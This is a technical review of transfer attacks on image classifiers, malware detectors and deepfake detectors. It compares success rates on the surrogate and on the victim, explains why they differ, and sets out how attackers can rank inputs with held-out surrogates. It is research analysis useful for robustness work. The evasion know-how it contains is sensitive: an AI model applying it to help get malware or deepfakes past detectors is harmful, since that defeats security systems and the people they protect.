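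Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied four of the eight cases to five detectors of manipulated face images. They averaged the victim's error rate on attacked images over all detectors or pairs of detectors:

| Attack | Same detector | Different detector | Same detector, second dataset | Different detector, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, which takes several small steps | 99.6% | 89.8% | 65.1% | 66.7% |
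| Fast gradient sign method, a single step | 71.7% | 56.5% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| FPBA, designed for detectors of generated images | 85.8% | 59.9% | 45.5% | 51.5% |

Serrano and colleagues trained all five detectors on FaceForensics++, and in the "second dataset" columns only the attacked images come from another dataset, Celeb-DF-V2. These figures therefore do not reverse the earlier finding, even though changing the dataset reduced attack success more than changing the architecture did. In the third column of figures, the same trained detector was both surrogate and victim, so the fall from 99.6% to 65.1% cannot come from a difference between two models. It shows that the attacks succeeded less often on images unlike those the detectors had learned from. The detectors were also considerably less accurate on such images before any attack, which makes the two halves of the table hard to compare.

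The studies do disagree about the effect of architecture. Moving PGD to a different detector lowered attack success by 10 points on familiar images, and moving FPBA lowered it by 26. Both drops are far smaller than the near-total failure that Alecci and colleagues describe.

### An unseen type of deepfake detector

The gap was wider in another experiment on deepfake detectors, also from January 2026. Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, crafted inputs on two surrogate convolutional networks and tested them on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They used 710 fake images and counted an attempt as successful if the detector labelled the altered image real. Their system, also called ARMOR, uses language models to adjust and blend three existing attacks. Its success rate was 1.000 on the surrogates and 0.396 on the transformer.

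The gaps were even wider for seven established attacks, which fooled at least one of the two surrogates in 91 to 100% of attempts but the transformer in only 4 to 20%. Calculated from the transfer rates that Lee and colleagues report, the actual rate for each of these attacks is the same as the potential rate after rounding.

ARMOR's 0.396 is a doubtful result for a hidden victim. Lee and colleagues state that the attacker has no access to the transformer, yet the formula ARMOR uses to blend the attacks includes the transformer's confidence in the wrong label, and the experiment allowed up to 10,000 queries per image. When they replaced the adaptive blending with a plain average of the three attacks, success on the transformer fell to 1%. Such a drop would be expected if ARMOR relied heavily on feedback from the victim, although the test does not isolate the feedback.

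The 1.000 and the 0.396 may not have been measured on the same images either. ARMOR selects its output differently for surrogates and for an unseen victim. On a scale where 1 means identical to the original, its altered images averaged 0.98 in the surrogate tests and 0.70 in the transformer test. Images from the seven established attacks scored the same or nearly the same in both tests, so their 4 to 20% is the better estimate of what an attacker without feedback could have expected from this pair of architectures.

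### Which differences cost the attacker most?

Attacks succeeded least when the target had a defense that the surrogate lacked or used features that the attacker did not know. With adversarial training, the perceived success rate was 94% and the potential rate was 1%. With cropped images, the rates were 67% and 3%. Each result comes from a single study of handwritten digits, and an unknown part of the gap in the cropping result comes from training a separate network.

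Architecture has been tested much more widely, with conflicting results. Differences in how far the attacker may change an image explain only some of the conflict. Serrano and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both attacked deepfake detectors and allowed nearly the same change per pixel, 9 and 8 steps out of 255. In the first study, 90% of PGD inputs fooled a different detector. In the second, the best established attack, also a version of PGD, fooled a transformer 20% of the time. Serrano and colleagues had trained all their detectors on the same images, whereas Lee and colleagues transferred attacks from convolutional networks to the transformer. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the drop in success depends on how different the two models are, so knowing only that their architectures differ is not enough to predict a success rate.

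The effect of having different training data is the least certain. Suciu and colleagues found potential rates below 20% when the attacker had most of the victim's images, while Papernot and colleagues found rates of at least 49% when the attacker had none. The DUMB experiment suggests that training data matters less than architecture, but its two image collections came from similar searches and were manually cleaned in the same way. An attacker who collected and labelled data differently from the victim could have less success.

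## Why does a surrogate overstate success?

Three problems can make a test on a surrogate too optimistic, and fixing one may not fix the others. The surrogate's decision boundary does not exactly match the victim's. The attack searches for any input that fools the surrogate, so it can exploit peculiarities that the victim does not share. And an attacker who tries many attack settings and keeps the one that does best on the surrogate will often choose one that did well by luck.

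### A linear example

Two detectors with flat decision boundaries are enough to show the first problem. Each detector scores a file by its margin, which is its distance from the boundary, counted as negative on the benign side. Let w_S and w_V be the normals of the surrogate and the victim, the vectors of length 1 that are at right angles to each boundary and point towards the malicious side. The angle between them is 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5. The cosine would be 1 if they pointed the same way and 0 if they were at right angles. A malicious file starts with a margin of 1 on both detectors.

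The attacker knows only the surrogate, so the obvious move is straight towards the surrogate's boundary, in the direction −w_S. After a step of length t, the two scores are

g_S = 1 − t and g_V = 1 − 0.5t.

| Length of step | Surrogate's score | Victim's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | −0.01 | 0.495 | Fools the surrogate only |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | Fools the surrogate only |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | Reaches the victim's boundary |
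| 2.1 | −1.1 | −0.05 | Fools both |

With a perturbation budget of 1.5, every file in this position evades the surrogate but not the victim. The perceived success rate is 100%, and the actual and potential rates are both zero.

The victim in this example is no harder to fool than the surrogate. A step of 1.01 in the direction −w_V would get past it, and a step of 1.16 along the line midway between the two directions would get past both detectors. Both steps are well within the budget, but the attacker cannot find a successful attack without knowing w_V.

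A step of length ε along the surrogate's normal fools the victim only if ε times the cosine of the angle between the two models' normals is greater than the file's margin on the victim. Margins vary from file to file, so actual success rates are rarely 0% or 100%. For example, if the cosine were 0.5 and the margins on the victim were spread evenly between 0 and 2, a budget of 1.5 would work for files with margins below 0.75. That is 37.5% of the files, while the success rate measured on the surrogate would still be 100%.

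Transfer is often asymmetric, in that inputs crafted on model A may fool model B less often than the reverse. Katzir and Elovici describe studies that doubted whether similar boundaries explain transfer, partly because of this asymmetry, since similarity is the same in both directions. Unequal margins are enough to produce it. Suppose the cosine is 0.8 and a file has a margin of 1 on A and 1.5 on B. A step just long enough to fool B lowers A's score by 1.2 and fools A too. A step just long enough to fool A lowers B's score by only 0.8, which leaves it at 0.7 and doesn't fool B.

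### Gradient alignment

Most real classifiers have curved boundaries, but over a short enough step a smooth score changes almost linearly. The gradient then does the job of the normal. It is the direction in which a model's loss rises fastest, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this approximation to compare an attack crafted on a surrogate with a white-box attack on the victim. If the budget ε limits the straight-line length of the change, the victim's loss rises by about

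- ε × (size of the victim's gradient) in the white-box attack, and
- ε × (size of the victim's gradient) × (cosine between the two gradients) in the transferred attack.

The cosine, called gradient alignment, is therefore the transferred attack's effect as a fraction of the white-box attack's effect. In the linear example, a budget of 1.5 lowers the victim's score by 1.5 in a white-box attack and by 0.75 in a transferred one.

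Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the victims on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones, without querying the victims. When the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the victim's, the victim's error rate under the transferred attack was closer to its error rate under the white-box attack, and the correlation was statistically significant. An experiment on Android malware confirmed the main findings.

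Alignment alone does not give a success rate. Demontis and colleagues point out that alignment is a relative measure, because the damage also depends on the size of the victim's gradient. An attack crafted on a well-aligned surrogate can still fail on the victim if the victim's score changes slowly or its margins are large.

The approximation also becomes less reliable as steps grow longer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which different models had nearly orthogonal gradients. If the linear approximation were exact, almost nothing would transfer between such models. Yet their decision boundaries aligned, and transferable untargeted inputs were fairly easy to find. Targeted ones were much harder to find, as would be expected when gradients are poorly aligned and the attack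 has to reach one particular region.

More recently, *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) compared gradient alignment with measured damage across pairs of different models and found no significant relationship (rank correlation 0.20, p = 0.70). The transferred attacks affected even some victims whose gradients were no better aligned with the surrogate's than random directions. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the correlation and p-value imply only about six pairs. The paper also concludes that the way the surrogate was fitted probably created the differences in damage that alignment was meant to explain.

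Gradient alignment may help explain why a defended victim can be much harder to fool than an undefended surrogate. *RobustBlack* (2024) measured the cosine similarity between surrogate and victim gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images. Victims built to resist attacks aligned better with similarly robust surrogates than with ordinary ones, even when the robust surrogates had very different architectures and sizes. An attacker who does not know about the defence would probably choose an ordinary surrogate, whose gradients align less well with the victim's.

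### Stopping at the boundary

Some attacks look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate and stop there. In the linear example this is the step of 1.01, which leaves the victim's score near 0.5. If the budget were raised to 2.5, an attacker who still stopped at 1.01 would do no better against the victim, but one who used the whole budget would fool it every time. Both would see 100% success on the surrogate.

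Demontis and colleagues therefore distinguish minimum-distance attacks from maximum-confidence attacks, which use the available budget to push the input as far as possible into the wrong region. They say it is widely accepted that maximum-confidence attacks transfer better. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) had already used this principle against a defence called defensive distillation. Its attack looked for inputs that an undefended model mislabelled with high confidence, and these inputs also fooled the defended model.

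Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, recorded whether the surrogate or the victim failed first. They trained five support vector machines with curved boundaries on separate sets of 10,000 digit images and used each as a surrogate for the others. Because the two models might fail at different times, they changed each image in 15 steps and continued after it had crossed the surrogate's boundary. The victim mislabelled 65 to 72% of the images within the 15 steps, but failed before the surrogate in only 7 to 11% of cases. Most of the successes came at or after the step where a minimum-distance attack would have stopped. The 65 to 72% range slightly overstates what an attacker could achieve against a hidden victim, because the attacker has to choose one version of each image to send and cannot see at which step the victim fails.

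The extra distance needed to fool the victim as well can be small. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured it for digit classifiers by moving each image in a straight line in the direction of the attack and noting where it crossed each model's boundary. The surrogate's boundary was 1.64 units away on average. The victim's crossing point differed from the surrogate's by an average of 0.32 units, or 0.63 if the victim had undergone adversarial training. The attack used a budget of 5, so it went well past both boundaries. A budget of 1.7 would have fooled the surrogate on a typical image, but would have moved the image only 0.06 units past the surrogate's boundary, which is less than the average difference between the models.

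These distances are averages, and the boundaries could be much further apart on individual images. They also come from an easy task on which all the models had learned much the same thing. Tramèr and colleagues built a modified version of the digit dataset on which attacks did not transfer between linear and quadratic models, even though both were accurate and easy to attack directly.

### Inputs fitted to one model

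So far, the difference between the two boundaries could be due to where the file happens to lie. An attack makes the overstatement worse because its changes are optimized against the surrogate rather than chosen at random, and the target does not share some of the surrogate's weaknesses.

Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many weaknesses two models have in common. For each image they counted mutually perpendicular directions in which a change of fixed size fooled the surrogate, and then how many of these also fooled the victim:

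| Type of model | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks | 44.3 | 24.9 |
| Convolutional networks | 15.2 | 2.2 |

An attacker who can see only the surrogate cannot directly tell which directions the two models share. The steepest direction seems more likely than most to be shared, since a single step along the gradient still transferred between the convolutional networks 68% of the time.

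Researchers often describe the problem as overfitting. The attack fits the altered input to the surrogate, and the input may then fail on other models, much as a classifier that memorises its training examples does badly on new ones. Jiang and Chen (2026) write in *The Scissors Effect* that basic gradient attacks overfit to the surrogate's "local curvature". This may be why the iterative attack that Kurakin and colleagues tested transferred much less often than their single-step one.

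An attack can overfit more to a surrogate whose loss is irregular. Demontis and colleagues trained a more complex and a simpler version of several types of classifier, mostly by varying how strongly training penalised large parameters. The simpler versions were better surrogates on average, even when they had only 20% of the surrogate training data. To find out why, they retrained the surrogates on ten different samples of data and measured how much the loss at a given input varied. Attacks crafted on the more variable models transferred less well. A change to an input that works because of one training sample may not fool even the same type of model trained on another sample.

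The complex models were also easier to fool directly. For one digit, a change of 0.45 was enough to get past the complex linear classifier, while the simple one required 1.7. An attacker who compared surrogates by their perceived success rates would therefore tend to prefer the complex one, even though it is worse for predicting success against the victim.

A similar conflict arises with input diversity, a technique that randomly resizes and shifts the image at every step of the attack so that the result depends less on the surrogate's fine detail. According to Jiang and Chen, the researchers who introduced it found that success on the surrogate fell as success on the victim rose. In their own tests, Jiang and Chen measured average success on four ImageNet victims:

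| Surrogate | Without input diversity | With input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 76.0% | 65.7% |

They suggest that random resizing averages out noise in the ordinary surrogate's gradient but also shifts the gradient away from its proper direction. An adversarially trained surrogate's gradient has little noise to remove, so resizing only makes it worse. They consider this explanation possible but not established. It is also unclear whether a robust surrogate is generally the better choice. It was clearly better in this experiment, but *RobustBlack* found that using one weakened attacks on undefended victims.

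### A theory of attacks on several surrogates

If an input can overfit to one surrogate, crafting it on several at once should help. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, developed a theory of this approach by adapting existing work on how classifiers generalise to new data. They treat the surrogates as a sample of models, and an input fitted to that sample must work on new models.

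The theory compares two averages. Let L_avg(x′) be the average loss of the attacker's n surrogates on an altered input x′, and let L_exp(x′) be the expected loss over all the models that could plausibly have been trained for the task. The attacker would prefer to maximise L_exp but cannot calculate it, so they choose the x′ within the budget that maximises L_avg, which they can calculate. If the loss is 1 when a model is fooled and 0 when it is not, L_avg is the share of surrogates that the input fools, and L_exp is the chance that it fools a plausible model drawn at random.

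Let x* be the input within the budget that has the highest expected loss. Yao and colleagues define the transferability error of x′ as

L_exp(x*) − L_exp(x′),

which is how far the attacker's input falls short of the best possible one. They then prove that this error is at most twice the largest difference between L_avg and L_exp on any input. The proof is short. Since x′ maximises the average over the surrogates, L_avg(x′) is at least as large as L_avg(x*), and so

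L_exp(x*) − L_exp(x′) ≤ [L_exp(x*) − L_avg(x*)] + [L_avg(x′) − L_exp(x′)].

Neither bracket can exceed the largest difference between the two averages, which gives the factor of two.

Transferability error differs from the gap between perceived and actual success, and either can be large while the other is zero. Suppose an input fools all five surrogates but only 30% of plausible models, and no other input within the budget fools more. The transferability error is zero, but perceived success exceeds actual success by 70 percentage points. Now suppose the best input the attacker has found fools two of five surrogates and 40% of plausible models, while an undiscovered input within the budget would fool 90%. The transferability error is then 50 points, even though perceived and actual success are both 40%.

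The second bracket in the proof, L_avg(x′) − L_exp(x′), is much closer to the perceived-actual gap, because it compares the same input on known and unknown models. Yao and colleagues bound the average size of this difference in an appendix. For independent surrogates and a loss between 0 and 1, their bound simplifies to

√(I / 2n),

where I is the mutual information between the surrogates and the altered input, a measure of how much the input reveals about the particular models used to make it. An input that would have come out the same whichever surrogates the attacker happened to train has I = 0 and no gap on average. The more closely an input depends on its surrogates, the larger the gap can be.

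### More, more diverse and simpler surrogates

Based on their bounds, Yao and colleagues advise using more surrogates, making them more diverse, and making them simpler if the attack is overfitting. The bounds support the direction of this advice but give little indication of how much it will help. When the surrogates are independent, one of the two terms in the main bound depends only on how many there are. With a loss between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, that term alone stays above 1 until the attacker has more than 170 surrogates. The transferability error cannot exceed 1 on this scale, so with fewer surrogates the bound does not exclude any possible value of the error.

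They tested the advice with 54 small networks, which combined six architectures, three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. The victim was a separate, larger network, ResNet-18. They ran the tests on two sets of small greyscale images and one set of colour photographs. Success on the victim rose consistently as they increased the number of surrogates in an attack, up to 18.

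That result is good evidence for using a larger collection, but it does not separate the effect of size from that of diversity. The researchers added fully connected networks first and convolutional ones afterwards, so the collection became more varied as it grew. The later surrogates also resembled the victim more closely, since ResNet-18 is convolutional too.

The evidence for diversity is weaker still. Yao and colleagues split the expected loss into the loss of the models' average prediction and the variance between their predictions. The variance was about ten times smaller than the first term, and about a hundred times smaller in one set of tests. They acknowledge that some other researchers improve transfer by instead making the surrogates' gradients agree more.

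Making a surrogate simpler strengthens the attack only up to a point, because a surrogate that is too simple to learn the task well gives an attacker little information about the victim. A further test capped the size of the surrogates' parameters at different levels and measured average accuracy under attack, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Accuracy was 80% with the loosest cap, 78% with a moderate one and 92% with the tightest.

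An attack can succeed much more often on the surrogates than on other models, even when the surrogates are varied. In an ImageNet test by Yao and colleagues, a standard attack crafted on three different architectures fooled models of those architectures 89 to 100% of the time, but models of five other architectures only 37 to 77% of the time. Simplifying the surrogates raised the success rates on the other five by 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points.

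One reason is that the theory assumes that the surrogates and the victim come from the same population of models. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* that this assumption generally fails for hidden victims. A convolutional surrogate and a transformer victim can learn from the same images and still differ systematically in architecture and training. Zheng and colleagues therefore split an attack's expected failure on the victim into its failure on the population of surrogates and a "transferability gap" that depends on how far the victim's population differs from the surrogates'. Adding surrogates of the same kind can improve the estimate of failure on the surrogate population, but it cannot reduce the gap, because testing more convolutional networks does not show how a transformer behaves.

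### Choosing the luckiest result

Attackers and evaluators usually try different step sizes, loss functions and surrogates and keep the combination that does best. Suppose an attacker compares 20 settings, each with a true success rate of 30% on the surrogate, and tests each on 50 inputs. The observed rates will scatter around 30% with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent results will average about 42%, almost two standard deviations above the true rate. At least one setting would score 40% or higher in 83% of such comparisons.

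The table shows the expected best result for other numbers of settings and inputs, with a true rate of 30% throughout:

| Settings compared | 50 inputs each | 500 inputs each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 32% |
| 20 | 42% | 34% |
| 100 | 47% | 35% |

The calculation assumes that the settings' results are independent of each other. If the attacker tests every setting on the same 50 inputs, easy inputs will raise all the scores together and the bias will be smaller. It will also be smaller if one setting really is much better than the others, since the attacker will then usually choose it because of its real advantage rather than a lucky score.

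The attack did succeed on 42% of those 50 inputs on the surrogate, but that figure overestimates how often the chosen setting will succeed in future. It can also make two models that are equally easy to fool look different. If the setting's true success rate is 30% on both models, and its lucky results on the surrogate are unrelated to its results on the victim, the experiment will show about 42% on the surrogate and 30% on the victim.

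Selection cannot explain most of the very large gaps in published experiments. Many of those attacks fooled the surrogate more than 90% of the time, and if a setting's true success rate on the surrogate is 99%, luck can raise the measured rate by at most one point. Selection bias matters more for attacks with moderate success rates, such as targeted attacks or attacks with small budgets.

If an evaluator picks the best setting by its results on the victim, the bias moves to the victim's success rate, making the attack look more dangerous than it is and the gap between surrogate and victim look smaller. Choosing separately for each input has an even larger effect. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, one attack's mean success rate rose from 7% when averaged over all the surrogates to 92% when an input counted as a success if the version from any surrogate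 fooled the victim. Those successes were real, not statistical luck, but the study treats the higher figure as an upper bound because an attacker facing a hidden victim would not know which surrogate's version to send.

### What fresh inputs can correct

To correct for a lucky choice, the attacker can fix the setting and then test it on inputs that were not used to choose it. The new result will average 30%, because luck on the old inputs does not carry over to the new ones. With only 50 new inputs, the result will still vary by about 13 percentage points either way, but it will no longer be systematically too high.

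Fresh inputs do not correct the other two problems. In the linear example, the attacker could test a thousand new files with the same margins and a budget of 1.5, and all would evade the surrogate but not the victim. The larger sample would only make the attacker more confident in a wrong estimate of the attack's success. Fresh inputs also do not prevent overfitting to the surrogate, because the attack fits each new input to the same surrogate.

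To detect that kind of overfitting, the attacker needs a held-out surrogate that was not used to craft or choose the inputs. Testing on it will expose changes that exploit one model's peculiarities, but both surrogates may differ from the victim in the same larger ways. Suppose the held-out surrogate's normal has a cosine of 0.9 with the first surrogate's and 0.5 with the victim's, and the file again has a margin of 1 on every model. A step of 1.5 along the first surrogate's normal lowers the held-out surrogate's score to −0.35, so the file evades it too, but the victim's score is still 0.25 and the victim still detects the file.

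## Can an attacker tell in advance which inputs will work?

Even an input that fools a held-out surrogate may fail on the victim, so the attacker has to decide whether the chance of success is high enough given the consequences of a failure.

Suppose a success brings the attacker a gain G, a failure causes a loss L, and an input has a chance p of fooling the victim. Sending it brings pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only if

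p > L / (G + L).

If a failure is as bad for the attacker as a success is good, an input is worth sending when its chance of success is above 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.8 if a failure is four times as bad, and to 0.95 if it is 19 times as bad. Katzir and Elovici describe an airport traveller who would refuse an 80% chance, so being caught must be at least four times as bad for that person as getting through is good. A bulk sender who loses only a hundredth as much from a failure as they gain from a success can send any input with a chance above 1%.

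A failed attack can have consequences for the attacker even if it doesn't lead to an arrest. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) points out that a system may throttle a sender or suspend their account after flagging their inputs as bad. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds block lists and human review, and criticises attack research for often treating flagged queries as no worse for the attacker than unflagged ones. Both works discuss attackers who query the victim, but a defender can respond in the same way to a failed attack from someone who had not queried the victim before.

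The surrogate's output doesn't give the attacker p, because it only shows whether the input fooled that one model. Even if the attacker knew the transfer rate, it would only be an average. If 30% of the inputs that fool the surrogate also fool the target, each input might have a 30% chance of working, or 30% of them might be almost certain to work and the rest almost certain to fail. An attacker who requires p to be at least 0.8 should send nothing in the first case. In the second, the attack is worthwhile if the attacker can tell the two groups apart.

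### The case against prediction

Katzir and Elovici argue that an attacker who does not know a particular victim model's parameters has practically no way to predict whether a particular input will fool it. They reason that where training examples are sparse, the position of the model's decision boundary depends largely on the random weights from which training started, which the attacker cannot know.

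They tested this on an attacker who knows the victim's design and training data but not its initial weights. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST as the surrogate and made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 images. Every altered version fooled the surrogate. They then trained 100 victims that differed from the surrogate only in their initial weights, and recorded the share of victims that each altered image fooled. The mean share was 0.08 for untargeted transfer and 0.02 for targeted transfer. Very few images averaged 0.8 or more in the untargeted test, and none exceeded 0.6 in the targeted one.

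A second experiment used larger networks and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 100 altered versions of each of 100 images. The mean shares rose to 0.36 untargeted and 0.23 targeted. Another returned to the MNIST inputs but replaced the victims with 100 random forests, so the attacker no longer knew what kind of model the victim was. The table shows the untargeted results, with the standard deviation as the measure of spread:

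| Victims | Mean share fooled | Average spread among versions of one image | Spread among all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, MNIST | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Random forests, MNIST | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The inputs fooled the forests far more often than the networks, but the correlation between an input's results on the two kinds of victim was only 0.24. Katzir and Elovici conclude that a test in the attacker's laboratory cannot predict success on an unknown victim.

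In the remaining experiment, Katzir and Elovici tested how much an input's success depends on the surrogate. They trained two surrogates for CIFAR-10 that differed only in their initial weights, and attacked the same images on both with matching settings. The two altered versions of an image had the same result against the victims 82% of the time for targeted transfer and 80% for untargeted. Most of that agreement came from inputs that never fooled any victim. Without them, agreement fell to 14% and 27%.

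They infer from this that transfer attacks pose little threat when the attacker must not fail. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, still cites the argument for the view that reliable prediction for a single input is nearly impossible.

### Ranking inputs with held-out surrogates

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, accept that the attacker cannot be certain about any one input and ask which inputs have the best chance. (Elovici is an author of both papers.) They treat the victim as a random draw from F, the set of all models that fit what the attacker knows about it. The expected transferability of an altered input x′ with true label y is the probability that such a model mislabels it:

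S(x′) = P(f(x′) ≠ y), for f drawn at random from F.

The attacker cannot train every model in F, but can estimate the fraction that x′ fools by training a few more surrogates and testing x′ on them. With three extra surrogates, this estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so many inputs tie. In an example from Levy and colleagues, 1,000 inputs each fool all ten surrogates, so an attacker who wants the best 100 would have to pick at random.

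Their heuristic version breaks the ties using each model's confidence. For each extra surrogate, it subtracts the model's confidence in the true label from 1, then averages the results. An input that fools three extra surrogates scores 0.95 if it leaves each of them 5% confident in the true label, but only 0.60 if it leaves them 40% confident.

Transferability at k measures how well a ranking works. It is the share of the k highest-ranked inputs that fool the victim. If k covers every input, the order makes no difference and the figure is the success rate without ranking. The measure counts only the inputs that the attacker sends, so an attacker who crafts 100 inputs, sends the five ranked highest and succeeds with all five scores 100%, however the other 95 would have done.

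In a first test, the surrogate and the victim were both ResNet-50s trained on the same ImageNet images. The attack fooled the surrogate 98% of the time and the victim about 20%. It fooled the victim more often on the inputs that ranked highest when tried on three other models. Ranking by the models' confidence worked better than counting how many models were fooled, especially when selecting only a few top-ranked inputs.

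In their main experiments, Levy and colleagues used four datasets and five architectures. One model was the victim, one was the surrogate used to craft inputs, and three others ranked those inputs. The ranking models never included the victim or shared its architecture, except that when the victim was a vision transformer, one of them was a vision transformer of another size. Levy and colleagues excluded images that the victim already mislabelled before the attack, and counted any wrong label afterwards as a success.

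The table covers the 20 pairs per dataset in which the victim and the crafting surrogate had different architectures. The attack is PGD, and the ranges run from the worst pair to the best:

| Dataset | All inputs | Top 20% | Top 5% | Pairs with over 80% success in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 20–44% | 75–94% | 93–99.5% | 20 of 20 |
| Chest X-rays | 22–45% | 65–88% | 89–98% | 20 of 20 |
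| CIFAR-10 | 7–39% | 28–80% | 61–95% | 12 of 20 |
| Road signs | 1–22% | 5–91% | 15–100% | 3 of 20 |

If an attacker loses four times as much from a failure as they gain from a success, they need a success rate of 0.8 to break even. No pair comes near that rate without ranking the inputs, but the top 5% of ranked inputs exceed it for every ImageNet and X-ray pair.

The ranking failed most clearly on road signs. In some model pairs, few inputs transferred at all. Inputs crafted on EfficientNet fooled a vision transformer only 1% of the time, so even a perfect ranking could have reached only 20% success in its top 5%, which the surrogates' ranking did. In other pairs, the ranking missed inputs that would have worked. Among the top 5% of inputs crafted on ResNet-18, 68% fooled EfficientNet, compared with 100% for a perfect ranking. Levy and colleagues suspect that the dataset, with only about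 3,000 images, was too small to give the surrogates similar loss surfaces. The results for the three road-sign pairs that passed 80% seem, from the reported fractions, to rest on about two images each.

The experiments also favoured the attacker because the surrogates and the victim learned from the same training set. Except on CIFAR-10, they also all started from models pretrained on ImageNet. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* compared 60 detectors and found that sharing the same kind of pretraining raised transfer by 9 percentage points for one attack and 21 for another. The weaker ranking results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, although the perturbation budget there was also a quarter as large.

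### Do the two papers conflict?

Katzir and Elovici chose an attack that moves along the surrogate's decision boundary, partly because it can produce many different versions of an image. The resulting inputs lie very close to that boundary, and such inputs tend to transfer poorly. PGD, which Levy and colleagues used, can push an input well past the boundary. The low transfer between the MNIST networks may reflect the choice of attack as much as it reflects transfer in general.

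The agreement figures of 14% and 27% compare two altered versions of the same photograph, one crafted on each surrogate. An attacker with a held-out surrogate would instead test the exact image they intend to send, so the figures don't measure how well that test predicts success. A photograph may well transfer when altered on one surrogate but not on the other, for instance because it lies farther from the first surrogate's boundary and the attack had to change it more. Testing the finished image on another model could reveal such a difference.

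The analysis also drops the inputs that never transferred, which the reported percentages imply were about 79% of the targeted cases and 73% of the untargeted ones. An attacker who could recognise these inputs in advance would avoid the loss L each time.

Katzir and Elovici did not test a held-out surrogate, but their figures are detailed enough to calculate what one would have achieved. Let p be the share of victims that an input fools. Suppose the attacker trains one more network in the same way as the victims and keeps only the inputs that fool it. A given input fools both this network and the victim with probability p × p. Across all inputs, the chance that a kept input fools the victim is the average of p² divided by the average of p, which equals

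(m² + s²) / m,

where m is the mean of p and s its standard deviation. For CIFAR-10 this is (0.36² + 0.45²) / 0.36, or about 0.92. One extra check would have raised the attacker's chance from 36% to 92%.

When the held-out model and the victim are of different kinds, the correlation of 0.24 takes the place of part of this formula. (The calculation assumes that the correlation describes the same untargeted results as the means.) The full set of results is:

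| Victim | No check | After fooling one held-out network | After fooling one held-out forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, CIFAR-10 | 36% | 92% | not tested |
| Network, MNIST | 8% | 49% | 10% |
| Random forest, MNIST | 74% | 94% | 93% |

A surrogate can therefore help an attacker choose inputs even though the correlation is low. Only 8% of the MNIST inputs would pass a check on a network, but 94% of those would fool a random forest. Checking inputs on a forest before attacking a network is almost useless, because about three quarters of them pass. A held-out surrogate filters inputs better if it is hard to fool, even when it is a different type of model from the victim.

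These figures undermine the claim that laboratory tests cannot predict transfer, but none of the experiments offers the person at the airport what they want, which is something close to certainty about a single attempt. In the MNIST experiment, even an attacker who knew the victim's design and all its training data would have had only an even chance of success after one check.

### Many images or only one

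An attacker who can choose among inputs is in a much better position than one who must make a particular input work. Levy and colleagues contrast a malware author who can pick any of several malicious files with someone who wants to falsify one patient's scan. The malware author can discard the difficult files, while the attacker with the scan can only look for a better version of it.

On MNIST, Katzir and Elovici measured a spread of 0.02 among versions of one image and 0.18 among all inputs. A version two standard deviations better than its image's average would therefore fool only four more victims in every hundred. On CIFAR-10 the same advantage would fool 38 more, so choosing among versions could help there. If the spread is similar for every image, differences between images account for about 99% of the variance on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10.

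Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) found the same unevenness in a larger experiment, reported in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked 19,025 ImageNet images that seven models had all labelled correctly. Each image could transfer up to 42 times, once for each ordered pair of models. Averaged over three attacks, 585 images transferred fewer than five times and 1,743 transferred more than 25 times.

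Before attacking, an attacker can partly predict which images will transfer. Images tended to transfer more often when the models' second choice of label came close to the first, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.58 depending on the attack. This moderate relationship seems to weaken when the attacker has only one model to consult. Levy and colleagues tried ranking images by the crafting surrogate's confidence and by how much random noise disturbed it. These methods gave a useful ranking in only 45 of 100 combinations of surrogate and victim, and only for the smallest values of k. The held-out models provided information that the crafting surrogate alone did not.

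Ranking helped much less when Levy and colleagues held the image fixed. They made 27 versions of each image by running PGD from random starting points with slightly different settings, then sent the version that the held-out surrogates ranked highest. In their results section, they call the improvement modest, with the largest gains where the surrogate shared the victim's architecture. They are more positive in their conclusion about attacks on a single specific image, but their strongest supporting figures come from choosing the best version of each of 100 images and then choosing the best 5, 10 or 20 images. Most of that advantage could come from selecting images rather than versions. The smallest group also has only five images, so each success changes its success rate by 20 percentage points.

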